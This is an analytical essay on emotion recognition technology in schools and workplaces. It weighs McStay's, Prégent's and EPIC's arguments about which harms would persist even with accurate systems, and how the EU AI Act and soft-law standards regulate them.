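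The decision does not clearly show that Microsoft thought the science had failed, because the company withdrew its labels for age, gender, hair and make-up at the same time, and detecting hair is not scientifically controversial. Microsoft worried that customers could use all these labels to stereotype or discriminate. It also kept the capabilities for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. That exception makes sense if one separates expressions from feelings. A blind user who learns that a friend is smiling gains information that sighted people already have, and can judge for herself what the smile means.

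### Systems without basic emotions

Newer companies have abandoned the short list of emotions, so a critique of Ekman alone would not apply to them. One such company is Hume AI, led by Alan Cowen, the emotion scientist behind the 2021 study of 6 million online videos. In a blog post about Hume's collaboration with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, McStay and his colleague Vian Bakir write that Hume recognises the faults of basic emotion theory and works with "greater precision and credibility". They add that it still uses reverse inference, because it infers emotion or intent from outward signals.

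They offer no test results for the first judgement, but Cowen's research gives it some support. He also worked on the 2024 study of people's filmed reactions, which compared facial expressions with participants' reports of their feelings. That is the right kind of comparison, although finding a pattern across a large sample is a smaller achievement than correctly reading one customer's mood during one call.

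Tests of facial coding software have become larger without necessarily moving in this direction. iMotions' *AFFDEX2 vs Open Source Toolkits* (2026) uses 7,805 videos of people watching advertisements, about 10.5 million frames. The viewers reacted spontaneously, and 37% were white, so the test avoids two weaknesses of older collections. It compares each program's output with action units marked by trained FACS coders. It can therefore show which program detects facial movements best, but it doesn't test the inference from movement to emotion.

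Multimodal systems, which combine the face with voice, words or other signals, need the same scrutiny. McDuff and Czerwinski reported in 2018 that such systems consistently did better than those relying on one signal. The meaning of that improvement depends on who labelled the emotions. If observers labelled the recordings, a model that also uses the voice may only have become better at predicting the observers' judgments. If the participants labelled their own emotions, it has become better at predicting what people say they feel.

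Words change the problem somewhat, because someone who types "I'm furious" has named the feeling, and a language model can respond without any theory of faces. But people also joke, exaggerate and hold things back, so the model still has to interpret the message. McStay doubts that context will resolve this ambiguity. He grants in the Technology and Society article that more data about a person's history and surroundings would improve accuracy. But he argues in the lab's statement that a meeting also depends on power, past relationships and what goes unsaid, which are hard to define and harder to measure. He predicts that Microsoft's meeting system would fail for this reason. That prediction goes too far, because a system can miss much of the context and still do better than one that analyzes only faces.

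His complaint about a handful of labels barely applies to Hume. Every system said to identify unstated feelings still relies on reverse inference, although richer signals may make the resulting errors less frequent. The problems of biased labels and secrecy do not depend on basic emotion theory. Any company could address both by publishing who labelled its data, whose faces and voices it used, and how often its results match what people say they feel.

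## Harms that would remain if the systems were accurate

Even if a company proved its readings were accurate, a school or employer would still have to decide whether to use them. In the 2022 essay on classrooms, McStay discusses the charge that emotion recognition is pseudoscience, then writes that "this is not the core problem".

McStay argues that criticizing emotion recognition only as pseudoscience invites more profiling, because companies can respond by collecting more data. If critics object that a face alone reveals too little, a company can add bodily signals, the person's history, local norms about showing emotion, and details of the situation, such as whether a child is at home or at school, who else is present and who is teaching. These additions may well make the readings more accurate, but they also mean watching the child more closely. Someone who objected only to the bad science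 would then have no grounds to object to the closer monitoring.

In his 2019 article on schools, McStay himself thought that methods that take account of context had a better chance of working than facial coding, and Barrett's call for context implies the same. This view is compatible with McStay's later concern about intrusion, since a method can be both more accurate and more intrusive, but in 2019 he gave intrusion less weight.

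McStay describes an experimental Intel classroom system that combines cameras with records of keyboard and mouse use and how long a pupil takes on each task. He fears this kind of data accumulation, although nothing in his account shows that Intel was responding to critics. The charge of bad science can also lead to less profiling. Microsoft cited the scientific dispute when it withdrew its emotion labels.

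### A classroom system that is never wrong

McStay closes his essay with a list of six problems. To see which would remain without errors, suppose a school installs a system that is always right about what its pupils feel and whether they are paying attention. The teacher's screen shows the state of all 30 pupils, minute by minute. One girl is bored by fractions on Monday and upset on Tuesday about a quarrel at home, and the system detects both feelings.

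The example assumes that the system is accurate, so doubts about its effectiveness, its validity and the representativeness of its training data no longer apply. The system would no longer falsely label Black pupils as angry. A teacher might still punish one pupil for being bored and excuse another, but the teacher would then be at fault.

Three of the other problems are commercial or institutional. McStay says that the vendor's financial incentives do not match the wellbeing of schoolchildren. He objects to companies using children's aggregated emotions to train software for unrelated purposes, such as testing advertisements. He also warns of mission creep, in which data from lessons is used in other decisions about a child, such as social scoring. Accurate systems would not solve these problems, and they would probably make the last two worse, because accurate readings are more useful to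 an advertiser or an admissions office.

School monitoring can harm pupils even when the information it collects is correct. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group in Washington, describes a case of mission creep in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). Some schools tracked pupils' searches about sexual orientation and gender identity, supposedly to prevent self-harm or searches for sexual material, and the tracking, though accurate, ended up outing pupils to parents and administrators.

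Legislators could address much of this by requiring a public, non-profit system that deletes its readings after each lesson, and by prohibiting any other use of the data. The three problems therefore concern how schools buy and govern the technology, and a well-run version might avoid them.

A chilling effect, in which people restrain harmless behaviour because they are or may be watched, is harder to eliminate by law. As evidence, McStay cites a 2021 report on emotion recognition in China by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19. The organisation found that students under Hanwang Education's Class Care System feigned interest and gamed the system to receive rewards.

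An accurate system would detect that the girl in the example was only pretending to enjoy fractions, so she would have to become interested or accept that her teacher knows she is bored. The pressure on her would probably shift from controlling her expression to changing her feelings, which seems worse, but nobody has been able to observe this. ARTICLE 19's finding that pupils adapt to a fallible monitor is only indirect evidence about a perfect one. EPIC also cites a survey in which 58% of students said that monitoring made them hold back their honest thoughts. That survey concerned school surveillance generally, where students had reason to hold back even if the software recorded them correctly.

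Lastly, McStay questions whether successful education needs automated empathy. This matters because data minimisation, a principle of data protection law, requires an organisation to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs. According to ARTICLE 19, the Chinese trials were unpopular with students and teachers, partly because of privacy and partly because the results gave teachers nothing to act on. For example, a correct report that a dozen pupils lost interest halfway through a lesson would not show whether the material or the teacher was dull.

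A perfectly accurate system would be easier to justify in classrooms than McStay allows. Vendors promise that every child in a crowded classroom will receive attention, and a teacher with 30 pupils can easily miss a quiet one who is in distress. Software that reliably found that child would be valuable, though it would be unnecessary if smaller classes or a school counsellor could do the same.

### Mental reserve and group privacy

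McStay objects to automated empathy in education even if it is useful. He writes that, even with improved methods, it conflicts with "the need for mental and emotional reserve", meaning the ability to keep some thoughts and feelings to oneself. For example, a girl may not want her teacher to know about a quarrel at home, and a more accurate system would leave her less control over whether the teacher finds out.

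United Nations guidance gives this view some support. McStay's lab submitted evidence on emotion data in schools and toys for General Comment No. 25, the 2021 guidance on children's rights in the digital environment. McStay reports that the published text treats emotion analytics as an interference with children's privacy and freedom of thought, rights that don't depend on whether the analysis is correct.

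The essay does not explain how much reserve a child needs, or why a perceptive teacher does not threaten that reserve too. One difference is that a teacher misses some things and forgets most of what they notice, while the system watches every pupil all the time and can keep a record.

A vendor might offer to show only the average mood of the class. Companies often argue that data protection law does not cover such aggregates because nobody can trace them back to an individual. McStay mentions the legal reply that the system must still process each person's data for a fraction of a second, but he rests his moral case on the idea that a group, as well as its members, can hold a right to privacy. If the head teacher receives a daily boredom score for the class, the score singles out no pupil, yet every pupil has a reason to act interested. Because each pupil knows about the camera, the example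 does not depend on group rights, so sceptics about group privacy can accept most of his conclusion.

### Why people need to be partly unreadable

Prégent (2026), a philosopher at Leiden University, defends reserve more fully in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*. She imagines systems that infer feelings reliably in real time from several kinds of signal and adjust for individual and cultural differences. She argues that people use expressions to reveal what they feel, but also to apologise, reassure and encourage, often before their feelings match the stance they are taking. Other people cannot see those feelings directly, so they have to interpret the expression, ask questions and sometimes change their minds. Prégent calls this resistance "epistemic friction" and thinks many social practices need it.

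Prégent gives the example of a person who apologises sincerely but is still irritated. If a device displays "irritation" to the listener, the apology may fail. She also imagines a teacher who hides frustration so as not to discourage a struggling pupil. A classroom camera that monitored the teacher as well as the pupils would expose the frustration, and a supervisor might judge the teacher for feeling it instead of for containing it. She uses the term "affective determinism" for a society that treats detected feelings as the authority on someone's sincerity or moral standing. She concludes that accuracy does not justify such systems and may sometimes be a reason to restrict them.

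Prégent considers the objection that social norms could adapt, as norms of privacy have adapted to other technologies. She replies that any new practice would lose something essential, because people could no longer commit themselves to a stance before their feelings matched it. This seems too strong, since a listener who knows that people often apologise while irritated might value the apology more for the effort behind it. The damage comes mainly from treating the system's reading as conclusive, and Prégent's own proposals address this. She would keep emotional data out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of sincerity, while accepting that closer scrutiny may be justified in a few high-stakes settings.

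Prégent also explains why Barrett's evidence cannot rule out accurate systems. A system could be accurate without each emotion having a fixed signature, as long as there was enough regularity across many signals, for a particular person, to support a reliable guess. Someone can therefore accept Barrett's whole critique of basic emotion theory and still expect the machines to improve, and would then need reasons like McStay's or Prégent's to oppose them.

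### Where McStay would allow it

McStay does not want a total ban. In his Technology and Society article, he asks whether emotion recognition is acceptable and answers that "it depends". He looks favourably on a game that uses signals from the player's body to improve play and does all the processing on the player's own device. He is much less keen on using such systems to judge performance in schools or workplaces. The game avoids most of the problems he lists later, because the data stays with the player, no teacher or manager sees it, and someone who dislikes being measured can play something else.

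McStay's view on schools hardened. In his 2019 article, he left conditional room for systems that did not rely on FACS, but by 2022 he had concluded that automated empathy technologies were "incommensurable with current and near future social values". Taken literally, that covers the game too, but the essay is about education, and even there he welcomes virtual reality that lets pupils explore other places and periods without measuring their bodies. The title of his and his colleagues' 2024 final report on a UK–Japan project, *Can we live well with Emotional AI? It depends*, suggests that his general position had not changed.

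In a UK-wide survey from 2020 by McStay's lab, 66% of respondents rejected outright the use of data about emotions to target political advertising on social media. For tracking at work through emails, cameras and voice, 58% did so, and McStay says the figures for the other uses, which included schools, cars and advertising displays, were similar to that. He takes these results as a sign of disquiet and mistrust. The survey did not include a question about a system known to be accurate, so it cannot show how many people disliked having their emotions read and how many doubted that the system worked. Telling half of the respondents that the system made no mistakes would have helped to separate the two.

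### Physiognomy and the case against separating the problems

The physiognomic critique holds that emotion recognition repeats the discredited practice of judging inner character from outward appearance. The research institute AI Now made this connection in a 2018 report. As quoted in The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), the institute linked physiognomy to Nazi race science and said that researchers feared a return of such ideas in emotion recognition software. Stark and Hutson's law review article *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the critique's name.

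The comparison with physiognomy is not exact. Physiognomists claimed to find lasting character in the shape of a face, and *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) quotes a 1778 definition of physiognomy that excludes "all temporary signs of emotions". Reading passing expressions was called pathognomy, and the publisher's description of McStay's *Automating Empathy* traces today's technologies to both practices.

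Software can go from detecting a passing state, such as attention in a lesson, to judging character. EPIC describes a Chinese firm that combines emotion recognition with grades to sort pupils into types, including the "falsely earnest" pupil, who listens attentively but does badly. Even if the system measured attention correctly every time, "falsely earnest" would be an unfair description of a child who listens but does not understand. The physiognomic critique therefore still applies to accurate systems when schools or employers use feelings to sort people into types.

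Andrews and her co-authors would resist McStay's separation of ethical faults from scientific ones. They argue that in machine learning systems the two are rarely separable in practice. Anyone who acts on a system's output also acts on a theory of what caused it, and if the theory is wrong, the action is likely to do harm. In one of their examples, medical software trained mainly on men's heart attacks attributes a woman's symptoms to anxiety, and the hospital sends her home untreated.

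This is a good description of the emotion recognition now on sale, which can get a pupil reprimanded by wrongly classifying them as bored. It does not contradict McStay, who puts validity first in his own list of problems and is asking which harms would remain if that one were solved. Also, most of the studies that Andrews and colleagues examine try to detect lasting traits, such as criminality or sexual orientation, rather than emotions. But they identify a risk in McStay's framing, since repeatedly discussing perfect machines may give the impression that vendors are close to building one.

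### A total ban, or none

EPIC wants governments to ban emotion recognition in all contexts. It argues that the systems do not work and that the harms to privacy and autonomy "exist regardless of the efficacy of the product". It would not make exceptions for medicine or safety. To deal with sleepy drivers, for instance, it prefers limits on driving time and sensors that detect swerving.

The second argument is strong for workplaces. EPIC describes systems that score employees for dissatisfaction, which an employer could use to find and dismiss people who are organising their colleagues. A more accurate system would make this more effective. But like most of EPIC's examples, this one depends on someone having power over someone else, so the argument does not apply to a person playing McStay's game at home. To justify a ban that covers the game, EPIC has to rely on the claim that the technology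 fails, which could become outdated.

Some defenders think the critics contradict themselves. A 2023 commentary, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse*, argues that critics call the technology both shockingly invasive and useless, yet it cannot violate anyone's privacy if it does not work.

That does not follow. A system has to film people and store data about them before it can get anything wrong, and an employer may act on a false reading as readily as on a true one. McStay's separation also removes the apparent contradiction, because the complaint about mislabeling people applies when the system fails and the complaint about exposing them applies when it works. The commentary's objection is fair against anyone who says that current software already reads minds and is also snake oil. The commentary also faults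 critics for ignoring the technology's possible benefits, and McStay does not weigh the case of the distressed child in the classroom in his essay.

### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act draws on both kinds of objection. It defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of the face, voice or heartbeat. The 2021 draft, which McStay discusses in his essay, classed the use of such systems with children as high-risk, meaning it would be allowed under certain conditions. The final Act of 2024 banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. Outside those two settings, emotion recognition is generally lawful but counts as high-risk.

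In Recital 44 of the Act's preamble, the legislators cited limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett's review had named. They also objected to the intrusiveness of the systems and the imbalance of power at work and in education. Perfect accuracy would resolve only the scientific objections. Since the ban makes no exception for accurate systems, the imagined classroom would be illegal in the EU unless the school could show a medical or safety purpose. A school might well try to show one by presenting the system as a way to find children at risk of harming themselves.

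The limits of the ban were still under discussion in 2026. The Dutch data protection authority had asked for comments on it in late 2024, and Emotional AI Lab's *Outputs* page lists a 2026 keynote by McStay at an event on the Act's treatment of emotion recognition, held with the authority and the Dutch Open Universiteit. One difficulty is that detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to infer a feeling. EPIC reports that Retorio, which sells coaching software for customer service staff, says the Act does not apply because its product only checks facial expressions. The same product suggests to employees what emotions other people might see in their expressions. EPIC wants the ban to cover any system that in effect infers emotion, whatever its maker calls it.

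In *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy*, McStay and Bakir see a wider gap. They argue that legal definitions, especially the one in the AI Act, rest on criticism of reductive, physiognomic systems that put crude labels on faces. Newer systems may respond to feeling without labelling it, either by design or incidentally. McStay and Bakir call the incidental case unintentional empathy. For example, a voice assistant trained only to keep callers satisfied might learn to slow down and soften its tone when a caller's voice shakes, without any part of it producing the word "distress".

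A regulator could argue that the assistant still infers emotion, since the Act does not require a label. The word "intended" is a bigger obstacle, because the company never set out to detect feelings. A companion app that works only with typed text falls outside the definition because it uses no biometric data. A successful campaign against bad face reading may therefore have produced a law that covers face reading better than the products that came after it.

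McStay and Bakir propose to fill the gap partly with soft law, meaning ethical standards and other guidance that the law does not enforce. They think it is most useful where the ethical problem is subtle, where guidance is needed before new products appear and where developers need detailed recommendations. One example is McStay's IEEE standard, 7014.1-2026, which covers emulated empathy in general-purpose AI systems that act as a user's partner, including companions and systems that never analyze faces.

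In his essay on schools, McStay named misaligned financial incentives as a core problem, and a voluntary standard does little to change those incentives. He seems to recognise this, since in *Emulated Empathy* (2025) he argues for combining soft law with regulatory safeguards. A school authority could also make compliance a condition of its contracts, which would give vendors a financial reason to follow the standard.
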